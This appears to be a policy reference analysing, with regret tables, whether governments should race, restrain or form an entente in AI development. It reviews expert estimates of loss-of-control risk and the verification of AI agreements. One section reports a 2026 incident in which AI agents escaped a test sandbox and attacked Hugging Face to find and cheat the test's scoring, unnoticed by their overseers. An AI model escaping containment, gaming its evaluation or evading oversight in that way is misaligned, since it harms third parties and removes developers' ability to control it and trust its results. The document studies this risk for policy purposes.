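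Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the side that comes second almost nothing, where the table gives it 10. He also argues that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. If the rival's AI can ruin both countries whether or not the government races, waiting offers no protection, and the loss from ruin cancels out when the government compares its options.

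The same cancellation occurs in part of the regret table. Racing and conditional restraint both include the full c against a determined racer, so the difference between them is 15 points however large c is. But Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, which describes only the determined racer's column. In the other two columns, a race may not happen unless the government starts one, so c can't cancel there.

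The entente's share of three quarters could be too low or too high. Kokotajlo discusses a similar plan, which he calls "burn the lead", in which the United States keeps racing but accepts as much regulation as it can without falling behind China. He expects this to gain a few months at most and thinks solving alignment will take far longer, partly because a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late to correct them. If he is right, the share should be close to the full c. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which could justify a share well below three quarters.

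The figure stays at three quarters even against a cooperative rival, because that rival accepts the offer only after the coalition has built a lead, and by then both sides have already run much of the risk. A supporter of the entente might also say this is too high, since a cooperative rival does stop racing once it accepts.

### The table at c = 40

Setting c at 40 turns every entry into a number. A full share of the risk lowers the payoff by 40 points, three quarters by 30 and half by 20.

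| Payoffs at c = 40 | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Unconditional restraint | 60 | −10 | −10 |
| Conditional restraint | 55 | 55 | 5 |
| Entente | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| *Best in column* | *60* | *55* | *25* |

A different strategy is best against each type, so no option has zero regret throughout.

In the opportunistic column, racing is worth 65 − 40 = 25 and unconditional restraint is worth 10 − 20 = −10. Conditional restraint stays at 55, because an honest agreement means no race, and the entente is worth 60 − 30 = 30. Subtracting each payoff from the best one, 55, gives a regret of 30 for racing, 65 for unconditional restraint, 0 for conditional restraint and 25 for the entente. The other two columns work the same way, with best payoffs of 60 and 25.

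| Regrets at c = 40 | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 15 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0 | 65 | 35 | 65 |
| Conditional restraint | 5 | 0 | 20 | **20** |
| Entente | 15 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Conditional restraint ranks first under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 20, and the entente ranks second with 25. The 5-point margin equals the deduction for verification, and no one could claim to know the table's entries to within 5 points.

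The regrets compare expected payoffs, so they may not match what a government feels afterwards. At a 10 percent risk, nine races in ten end without a loss of control, and the winner of one of those may feel no regret, even though the regret calculated for racing includes that risk.

The entente weakly dominates racing. Both score 45 against a cooperative rival, and the entente scores 5 points more against each of the other two. Spending part of the lead on safety saves the coalition a quarter of c, or 10 points. That offsets the 10 points the entente gives up against a cooperative rival and exceeds the 5 it gives up against each of the others. A government that accepted these numbers could rule out racing at the start. The tie in the first column arises only because c is set at 40. With a slightly lower c, racing would do better than the entente against a cooperative rival.

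### The misjudgment behind each worst case

Racing has its largest regret against an opportunist, a rival that cheats when there is no penalty but would comply under inspection. The government gets 25 from the race when it could have had an agreement worth 55, a regret of 30. Unconditional restraint also has its largest regret against the opportunist, because the government trusts the rival and the rival cheats. That regret is 65, the largest in the table.

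The entente also has its largest regret when the rival is an opportunist. The coalition offers benefits and relies on its lead for protection, but fear of being caught cheating would have held the rival to a better agreement.

Conditional restraint does worst against a determined racer, which the government tries to deter but can't. Its regret in that case is 20 points. Starting late accounts for 15 of those points, and the other 5 are the amount by which the entente's payoff exceeds that of racing.

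Three of the four largest regrets are in the opportunistic column, where each is measured from conditional restraint's disputed payoff of 55. If inspections are weaker than the table assumes, that payoff falls and the three regrets shrink with it. If it falls below the entente's 30, conditional restraint also has a regret in that column.

### Checking the shortcut

Subtracting a share of c is a shortcut. A loss of control does its own damage, but it also takes away whatever the outcome would otherwise have been worth, and a government that was about to win has more to lose than one that was about to be beaten. The exact payoff of a cell is

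V(1 − q) − Dq

where V is the value of the outcome if control holds, q is that cell's own probability of losing control, and D is how far below 0 the catastrophe lies. Roussel's formula for expected payoffs has the same form.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies how language models play an idealised AI race, uses a simpler version. A company that fails its risk draw loses the prize and everything else it has earned, so its payoff is multiplied by 1 − q, with no further loss subtracted. This sets D to 0, which may be reasonable for a company whose worst outcome is bankruptcy. On the scale used here, however, it would make losing control of AI no worse than a clean win for the rival.

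The exact formula can be written as V − q(V + D), whereas the shortcut subtracts q × 400 in every cell. The two agree when V + D is 400. Since D is 350, this happens when V is 50, the middle of the scale. For other values of V, the shortcut is off by q(50 − V). The largest error is 3.5 points, in the cell for racing against a cooperative rival, where V is 85 and q is 0.1.

The exact results below use a q of 10 percent for a full race, 7.5 percent for the entente and 5 percent for a one-sided race.

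| Exact payoffs, D = 350 | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 41.5 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 31.5 |
| Unconditional restraint | 60.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | 63.0 |
| Conditional restraint | 55.0 | 55.0 | 5.5 | **19.1** |
| Entente | 43.1 | 29.3 | 24.6 | 25.8 |

Conditional restraint still has the smallest maximum regret, and its margin over the entente grows from 5 points to between 6 and 7. Racing and the entente no longer tie, because the shortcut had favored racing most in the cell where racing was closest to a win. The entente now does better than racing against all three types.

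## How the choice changes with the risk of losing control

With c at 40, conditional restraint beat the entente by only 5 points. Officials will probably disagree about c more than about any other number in the table, so the obvious check is to vary only c.

### The switching values

Once c is above 10, racing has its largest regret against an opportunist. Racing yields 65 − c against that rival and conditional restraint yields 55, so the regret is c − 10. The entente yields 60 − 3c/4 against the same rival, so its regret is 3c/4 − 5, which is its largest once c passes 15. Conditional restraint does worst against a determined racer, where it yields 45 − c. When c is 20 or more, the best payoff against a determined racer is the entente's 55 − 3c/4, so conditional restraint has a regret of 10 + c/4.

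The recommendation changes where two of these expressions are equal:

- Racing and the entente tie when c − 10 = 3c/4 − 5, which gives c = 20.
- The entente and conditional restraint tie when 3c/4 − 5 = 10 + c/4, which gives c = 30.

Minimax regret therefore selects racing below 20, the entente from 20 to 30, and conditional restraint above 30. (Above c = 180 it becomes better to let a determined racer win than to race against it, and the last formula changes, but the recommendation doesn't.)

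| Largest regret | c = 10 | c = 24 | c = 40 | c = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | **0** | 14 | 30 | 70 |
| Unconditional restraint | 50 | 57 | 65 | 85 |
| Conditional restraint | 20 | 16 | **20** | **30** |
| Entente | 7.5 | **13** | 25 | 55 |

Up to c = 10, racing is the best reply to every type of rival, so a government that was sure c was that low would not need a regret table. Conditional restraint has a fairly large regret at c = 10 because it passes up an easy win over a cooperative rival. As c rises, that win is worth less, and the strategy's largest regret comes instead from starting late against a determined racer.

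At higher values of c, each extra point of c adds 1 point to racing's largest regret, 0.75 to the entente's and 0.25 to conditional restraint's. Racing and the entente have their largest regret against the opportunist, who would have kept an agreement that carries no race risk, so their whole share of c counts as regret. Conditional restraint has its largest regret against a determined racer. The best alternative there is the entente, which already carries three quarters of c, so only the remaining quarter counts.

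Minimax regret never selects unconditional restraint from this table, however dangerous the race. At every value of c, the largest regret for unconditional restraint is at least 25 points higher than for conditional restraint, because the opportunist races alone when inspections would have deterred it. Raising c doesn't make unconditional restraint the better choice, since the rival's project can still go wrong. If the table had only the cooperative and determined columns, minimax regret would select unconditional restraint above c = 70.

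### From points to probabilities

The switching values are in table points, so an official has to divide them by the harm of losing control before comparing them with a forecast. That harm is a value judgement, which no forecast can supply. One way to estimate it is to imagine that the rival is about to win cleanly, and that the government can instead take a gamble in which it either wins cleanly itself or loses control. The official then names the highest chance of losing control she would accept. A harm of 400 points corresponds to an answer of about 22 percent.

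| Harm in points | Highest risk she would accept | Racing gives way to the entente at | The entente gives way to conditional restraint at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 20% | 30% |
| 400 | 22% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 900 | 11% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Suppose two officials both put the risk of losing control in a full race at 10 percent. If the first sets the harm at 100 points, c is 10 and racing is best against every rival. If the second sets it at 400, c is 40 and she should choose conditional restraint. Their choices differ only because they disagree about the harm, so a risk estimate such as 5 percent can't by itself justify racing or rule it out.

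The exact payoff formula lowers the two thresholds slightly. At a harm of 400 they come to about 4.7 and 6.9 percent.

### What researchers were answering

An estimate can be used for the probability in c only if it is about loss of control and isolates the risk that a race adds. Hardly any published estimates meet both conditions.

The most widely quoted figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version 2025) reports the results of the 2023 round. Each participant answered one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added a 100-year limit. The third asked about the same outcome as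 a result of human inability to control advanced AI, which is closest to the table's definition of loss of control.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent on the basic version. At a harm of 400, a 5 percent risk makes c equal to 20, the point where racing and the entente tie.

Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median probability of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across the three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

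A median of 10 percent makes c 40. One year's change in the median is weak grounds for changing strategy, even though it would move a government from the edge of racing, past the entente, to conditional restraint. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when opinion has moved only a little, and the mean rose by just 2 points.

The results also depend on who replied. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about a tenth responded. They think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at those venues. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. Correcting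 for that would lower the share of the 2023 sample giving at least 10 percent from about 40 percent to about 20. By this reference's arithmetic, the same correction would lower the fourth survey's share from 51 percent to about 26 and bring its median below 10 percent. Nobody knows whether the actual bias is close to that large.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction questions. Grace thinks misunderstandings of the method have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard adapted the basic question, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets, and their audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. They mention the wording and the self-selected audience among the likely reasons for the gap between this and the survey's results. "Unimpeded" is closer to what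 c requires, since a race is roughly AI development that nobody impedes, but there is no way to tell how much of the gap the word explains.

None of these questions mentions a race, so the answers may be too low or too high as estimates of c. They may be too low because respondents presumably average over futures in which governments slow AI down and futures in which they don't, and would give a higher figure for a full race. They may be too high because they include the danger that would remain under restraint, which c should leave out. A result from the fourth survey suggests that this remaining danger is large: 34 percent of researchers said a slower pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34 percent said a faster one would. Many of those who see a serious risk apparently either doubt that slowing down would reduce it or think the benefits are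 worth it.

Repetition can make the 10 percent figure look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question word for word. The models' training data very likely includes discussion of the surveys, so their answer probably repeats human estimates and shouldn't count as a separate estimate.

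### Forecasts that compare two futures

One panel comes close to the comparison that c requires. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and experienced forecasters about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers under two scenarios. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In the slow one, it is only a capable assistant by then.

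| Median expert's probability of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Difference in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |
| c at a harm of 400 | 3.7 | 16 | 32 |

The last two rows were calculated for this reference. A government that looks ahead to 2050 would race, and one that looks ahead to 2100 would choose conditional restraint by a very small margin. If the harm were 900, c would be 36 for the 2050 horizon, and the government looking ahead to 2050 would also choose conditional restraint.

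Rapid progress isn't the same as a race, but the forecasters' reasoning applies fairly well to both. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The outcome they forecast, the death of ten percent of humanity, matches loss of control less well. Terrorists could cause that many deaths with a virus designed using AI, without anyone losing control of the AI, and an AI takeover that killed few people wouldn't count. The difference between the two medians is also only a rough guide to how much risk the typical expert thinks rapid progress adds.

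Other panels considered quite different outcomes. Participants in an earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If racing caused all of that risk, c would be 12 and a government would race. The article mainly covers a much more alarming study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10 percent probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual.

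The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the second study counted a million deaths, or losses of 100 billion dollars, as a catastrophe. Multiplying its 10 percent by a harm of 400 points would treat a very costly cyberattack as equal to the end of human control. An official also can't add the 18 risks together. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the categories overlap. The study compared two policies, and under cost-effective safeguards only five risks stayed above 10 percent. "Competitive dynamics" was not among them, although the experts ranked it as one of the five most severe risks. Moderate measures might therefore reduce the dangers of racing considerably, though the remaining risk could still be 9 percent.

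### Figures from inside the laboratories

People who build AI tend to give higher numbers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and gave a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

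*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports some higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because of that condition, Williams's figure is the closest of these to a forecast for a full race. Calculating c from it would also require his estimate for a world with a slowdown.

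Others are less exact. Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. This is the outcome c refers to, but the statement doesn't include a number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade did not seem unreasonable and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times Australia reports both remarks in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

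These people know the technology better than most survey respondents do, but they are not a representative sample. Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Most of those who agreed to appear also had views they wanted to share.

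| Estimate | What it covers | Probability | c at a harm of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die by 2050, rapid minus slow progress | 4 points | 16 |
| Researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) | 20 |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die by 2100, rapid minus slow progress | 8 points | 32 |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 10% (median) | 40 |
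| Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Over 40 |
| Irving | Extinction, no date | About 50% | About 200 |
| Williams (as reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 280 |

In every row except the panel's, the last column attributes the whole risk to racing, which overstates c to the extent that the risk would exist anyway. Even so, the estimates fall on both sides of the switching values. This is also true of the panel's two estimates alone, which make the best comparison.

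### What the incidents and risk reports add

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to cheat it. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know the attack was happening, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems pursuing a reward knowingly break rules meant to constrain them.

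The episode weakens one reason for setting c very low, the belief that AI agents will stay where developers put them or that somebody will notice when they don't. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the agents were pursuing a test score and people stopped them. Hubinger himself says that "the risk from present models is low", which Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes beside his figure for the next decade. The episode also doesn't show how much racing contributed. OpenAI might have designed the test more carefully without a competitor behind it, but we have no comparable case without that pressure to check this against.

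The more surprising the incident would have been in a safe world, the more it should raise c. Suppose an official had put the risk of losing control at 5 percent, and thinks such an incident is twice as likely if developers will eventually lose control than if they won't. Her odds double from 1:19 to 2:19, and her estimate rises to about 9.5 percent. At a harm of 400, c rises from 20 to 38, which is from the edge of the range for racing to well inside the range for conditional restraint. The factor of two is invented. An official who blames the incident on a badly designed test would use a factor close to 1 and leave c almost unchanged.

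In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 30.4 percent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent thought it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. "Plausible" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, so the answers can't be used to set a value for c.

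Developers also publish their own assessments. Anthropic issued a Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists both in its references. A company is well placed to assess its own models under its own safeguards, but the probability in c depends on what two governments and all their developers would do to stay ahead, with systems that nobody has built yet. So a finding that today's models are safe enough to release is compatible with almost any value of c.

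### When the risk itself is unknown

A government in this position knows neither the rival's type nor how dangerous the race is. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which Rendall and colleagues quote, concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A regret table can include this doubt by giving each rival type a low-risk column and a high-risk column, which makes six columns for three types. Here c is 10 in the low-risk columns and 80 in the high-risk ones, equivalent to risks of 2.5 and 20 percent if the harm is 400.

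| Regrets | Cooperative, c = 10 | Opportunistic, c = 10 | Determined, c = 10 | Cooperative, c = 80 | Opportunistic, c = 80 | Determined, c = 80 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 70 | 15 | 70 |
| Unconditional restraint | 15 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 85 | 25 | 85 |
| Conditional restraint | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Entente | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

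Conditional restraint wins by 25 points, compared with 5 at c = 40. The government gives up at most 20 points by holding back if the race turns out to be fairly safe, but it loses 70 by racing if the race turns out to be dangerous and the rival would have kept an agreement.

Adding values of c between 10 and 80 to the table would not change any strategy's maximum regret. Every payoff changes linearly with c, so a strategy's regret in any column is greatest at one end of the range. An official therefore needs to decide only the lowest and highest values of c to consider.

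Suppose she will say only that c lies between 0 and an upper bound B. For any B above 10, racing has a largest regret of B − 10. The entente's largest regret is 10 until B passes 20, and 3B/4 − 5 after that. Conditional restraint has a largest regret of 30 for any bound up to 80, because if the race is harmless and the rival cooperative, racing yields 85 and conditional restraint yields 55. Racing therefore minimizes the largest regret if B is below 20, the entente does if B is between 20 and about 47, and conditional restraint does if B is higher. At a harm of 400, a bound of 47 corresponds to a risk of just under 12 percent.

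The lower bound on c also has some effect. If she is sure that c is at least 12.5, or about 3 percent, conditional restraint replaces the entente at an upper bound of 30 instead of 47. Raising the lower bound further doesn't reduce that threshold.

### Who sets the upper end

The recommendation depends heavily on the highest risk officials are willing to take seriously, so an advocate of restraint might be tempted to offer a high estimate. Because states act on their perception of the danger, as Roussel points out, anyone who can change that perception can change the policy.

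The rule creates this temptation because it ignores how much support the high figure has. Consider an official who gives a 95 percent probability to c = 10 and 5 percent to c = 80. The payoffs are linear in c, so she needs only the average, which is 13.5, and at that value she should race. She would have to put nearly 29 percent on c = 80 before her average reached 30. The six-column table leads to conditional restraint whether half the experts support the higher value or only one does. (The section "Whether minimax regret is the right rule" discusses the general complaint that the rule gives too much weight to extreme cases.) An opponent can't offset this with a low estimate, because a range that starts at 0 already includes the lowest one possible.

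But once the upper bound is past 47, exaggerating it further to 100 or 300 doesn't change the recommendation. No value of c makes unconditional restraint the recommended policy. A claimed risk of 70 percent leads to the same policy as a claimed risk of 12 percent.

Excluding every estimate above 12 percent would also be hard to justify. In the fourth survey of researchers, 26 percent of respondents put the risk at 25 percent or more. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, as in Christiano's example, the true share would be about one in ten. The survey question was about AI in general, and some of the risk they estimated would remain without a race, but a tenth of the field is too large a share to dismiss their concern as something lobbyists invented.

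The harm figure would be easier to manipulate. Raising it from 400 to 900 points lowers the critical upper bound from just under 12 percent to about 5 percent, and no survey could show that 900 is wrong. An official can guard against this by answering the question about the gamble before she sees any estimates of the probability, and by keeping to her answer afterwards.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, decline to put figures on the paths from smaller wars to a loss of control, because they think the figures would give "false precision". That is reasonable for a research paper, but a government that left c out of its payoff table for the same reason would in effect be setting it to 0, and the table would then favor racing.

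A stricter safeguard would admit only estimates that name the outcome and the period and compare a world with rapid AI development to one without it. Of the panels and surveys above, only the Forecasting Research Institute's panel meets this standard. Its medians put c between about 4 and 32, depending on the horizon, and over that range the entente has the smallest maximum regret, at 19, against 22 for racing and 26 for conditional restraint. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours two estimates, one for current race conditions and one for a slowdown, which would also qualify if both refer to the same disaster. Admitting them would raise the upper end to at least 140 and make conditional restraint the best choice again. A median is also a questionable upper bound, because up to half of the panel's experts gave a higher figure.

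## Which other assumptions change the choice

Officials who agreed that c is 40 could still disagree about the other values in the table. At that value, the largest regret is 20 for conditional restraint and 25 for the entente, so changing another assumption can change the recommendation if it moves either figure by a few points. Each switching value below comes from changing one assumption while keeping the others at their base values. Both the table and the calculations were made for this reference.

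### How reliable inspection has to be

The base table gives conditional restraint 55 against an opportunist because it assumes that inspection always keeps such a rival honest. Suppose instead that it does so with probability p, and that otherwise the rival races in secret and nobody notices. The government then gets −10, as it would if it had held back unconditionally. Its expected payoff is

55p − 10(1 − p) = 65p − 10

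The entente gets 30 against the same rival, so its regret is 65p − 40. That equals conditional restraint's regret of 20 when p is 60/65, or about 92 percent. If inspection is less reliable than that, minimax regret selects the entente.

Conditional restraint's largest regret arises against a determined racer, so it is 20 whether p is 100 percent or 92. It begins to rise only when p drops below about 31 percent. Worse inspection lowers the best payoff in the opportunistic column, which is the benchmark for every strategy's regret there, so the entente's regret falls even though its payoff is still 30.

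The required reliability of 92 percent depends little on how much harm the cheating does. Conditional restraint stays ahead as long as its expected payoff against an opportunist is at least 50. If the government eventually notices the cheating and joins the race late, for a payoff of 5 instead of −10, the required reliability falls only to 90 percent.

Inspection can keep a rival honest 92 percent of the time without catching 92 percent of cheats, because an opportunist cheats only when the gamble looks worthwhile. Suppose it values the honest agreement at 50, a successful secret race at 70, and the race that follows discovery at 15. The last two figures mirror the government's entries, with the rival getting the rest of the 100 points and bearing the same share of c. The rival will then comply if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20/55, or about 36 percent. So p is best read as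 an official's confidence that the rival will find inspection threatening enough to comply. A rival that dismissed loss of control would be a determined racer. It would value the race after discovery at 55, more than the agreement, and would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

### False alarms, late starts and the other entries

**False alarms.** Inspectors may wrongly conclude that a compliant rival is cheating, and the government may start to race. Suppose this happens with probability f and the broken agreement is worth 5, the same as a late race against a determined racer. Conditional restraint is then worth 55 − 50f against a compliant rival. This falls to 50 when f is 10 percent, and the entente is the choice when f is higher.

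The opportunist's column again determines the result, because an opportunist deterred by inspection can also be falsely accused. If false alarms affected only cooperative rivals, the government could tolerate a rate of 40 percent. The 10 percent is in addition to the small allowance already included in the 5-point penalty for verification.

If inspectors treat weaker evidence as proof, they usually deter more cheating but make more false accusations. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, inspection would have to keep the opportunist honest 96 percent of the time instead of 92.

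**The late start.** Against a determined racer, the entente scores 25, and conditional restraint scores 20 minus a penalty for starting late. In the base table, the late start cuts the government's chance of winning from 60 percent to 45, which lowers the score by 15 points and produces a regret of 20. If the chance fell to 40 percent instead, the score would drop by 20 points and the regret would be 25, level with the entente.

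Conditional restraint would also lose its 5-point advantage if years of accumulated computing power raised the risk of losing control in the late race from 10 percent to 11.25 percent, even if the chance of winning stayed the same.

**The entente's share of the risk.** If the entente runs a fraction s of the full race risk, its payoff against an opportunist is 60 − 40s and its regret is 40s − 5. Against a determined racer, its payoff is 55 − 40s and conditional restraint's regret is 50 − 40s. Lowering s reduces the entente's largest regret and raises conditional restraint's by the same amount, so the gap closes twice as fast as it would if only one of them changed. The two regrets are equal at s = 0.6875. If a full race carries a 10 percent risk, lowering the entente's risk from 7.5 percent to about 6.9 percent is enough to close the gap.

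**The value of mutual restraint.** If mutual restraint is worth m, conditional restraint gets m − 5 against an opportunist, and the entente's regret is m − 35. That regret falls to 20 at m = 55, and below that the entente wins. For the same reason, conditional restraint loses to the entente if verification lowers its payoff by more than 10 points instead of 5.

Near the base values, one inequality covers all these changes. Let V be the value of conditional restraint against an opportunist and L the cost of the late start, both in points. Conditional restraint is the choice when

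V − L + 80s > 95

At the base values, the left side is 55 − 15 + 60 = 100. This leaves a margin of 5 points for errors in all the assumptions combined, so two small errors can together change the recommendation even if neither would alone. If inspection works 96 percent of the time and the late start subtracts 18 points, neither assumption has reached its switching value, but the left side falls to 94.4 and the recommendation changes to the entente.

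### Leaving out a kind of rival

Without the opportunist, minimax regret selects the entente, which has a largest regret of 15, compared with 20 for conditional restraint. Racing also has 15, but the entente weakly dominates it. Conditional restraint performs as it did before, while the entente does better because the table no longer includes the one rival that inspection would have deterred. The reliability of inspection has no effect on the result in this two-column table.

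Leaving out either of the other rival types doesn't change the choice. Without the cooperative rival, the largest regrets are still 20 and 25. Conditional restraint does badly only against the determined racer, so leaving that type out lowers its largest regret to 5.

Unconditional restraint can also be a better choice than conditional restraint in the two-column table, which includes only cooperative and determined rivals. Its largest regret is 45 − c/4, and conditional restraint's is 10 + c/4, so the two are equal at c = 70. Above that, starting a late race against a determined racer adds so much danger that the government does better to stay out.

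| Assumption | Base table | Conditional restraint gives way | With the exact payoff formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection keeps an opportunist honest | Always | Below 92% | Below 89% |
| False alarms break the agreement | Never | Above 10% | Above 13% |
| Cost of a late start | 15 points | Above 20 | Above 22 |
| Entente's share of the race risk | 75% | Below 69% | Below 67% |
| Worth of mutual restraint | 60 points | Below 55 | Below 53 |
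| Cost of verification | 5 points | Above 10 | Above 12 |
| Opportunist | Included | If left out | If left out |
| Cooperative rival | Included | No change | No change |
| Determined racer | Included | No change | No change |

In every row where the choice changes, it changes to the entente, with one exception. If the opportunist is left out and c is also raised above 70, or above 65 with the exact formula, the choice changes to unconditional restraint.

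### What inspectors could find

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of what states could verify under an AI agreement. To make the problem hard, it assumes that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that better algorithms will need less computing power. On those assumptions, states that signed an agreement today couldn't verify rules about what data centres compute, but they probably could after about five years of serious effort.

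In the proposed scheme, each data centre would issue cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what it has computed without revealing it. The inspected state would later submit the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Software there would check that the data matched the commitments and obeyed the rules, and neither side would see the other's secrets. Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce such commitments. New equipment in the network around the chips could produce them instead, and might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install. New features inside the chips would take several years, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

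This would work well for declared data centres, but an opportunist would presumably cheat in undeclared ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that prove how an AI chip has been used, but acknowledges that they provide no information about data centres without them, and that governments might therefore go on racing in secret.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. A classifier that searched satellite images missed four data centres in its sample, all below that size. At the equivalent of 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation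 fits in a 12-metre container.

Those results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. If a state conceals its facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also use sales to estimate how many chips would be unaccounted for. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unexplained.

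A hidden site of 100,000 chips would be about half a percent of the total, ignoring differences between chips. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using the last 1 percent of computing power could not keep pace for the first couple of years. If he is right, −10 is too low a payoff for undetected cheating early in an agreement, though the required reliability would still be close to 90 percent. A million missing chips would be about 5 percent, which is more than his claim covers.

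Secret training gets harder to detect with time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split a large training run among several innocuous-looking data centres. As algorithms improve, even sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips may need monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other sources for inspectors, including suppliers' records, news reports, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, which nuclear inspectors already carry out. Whistleblowers may be more important than any of these at small sites, but small sites also employ fewer people who could talk.

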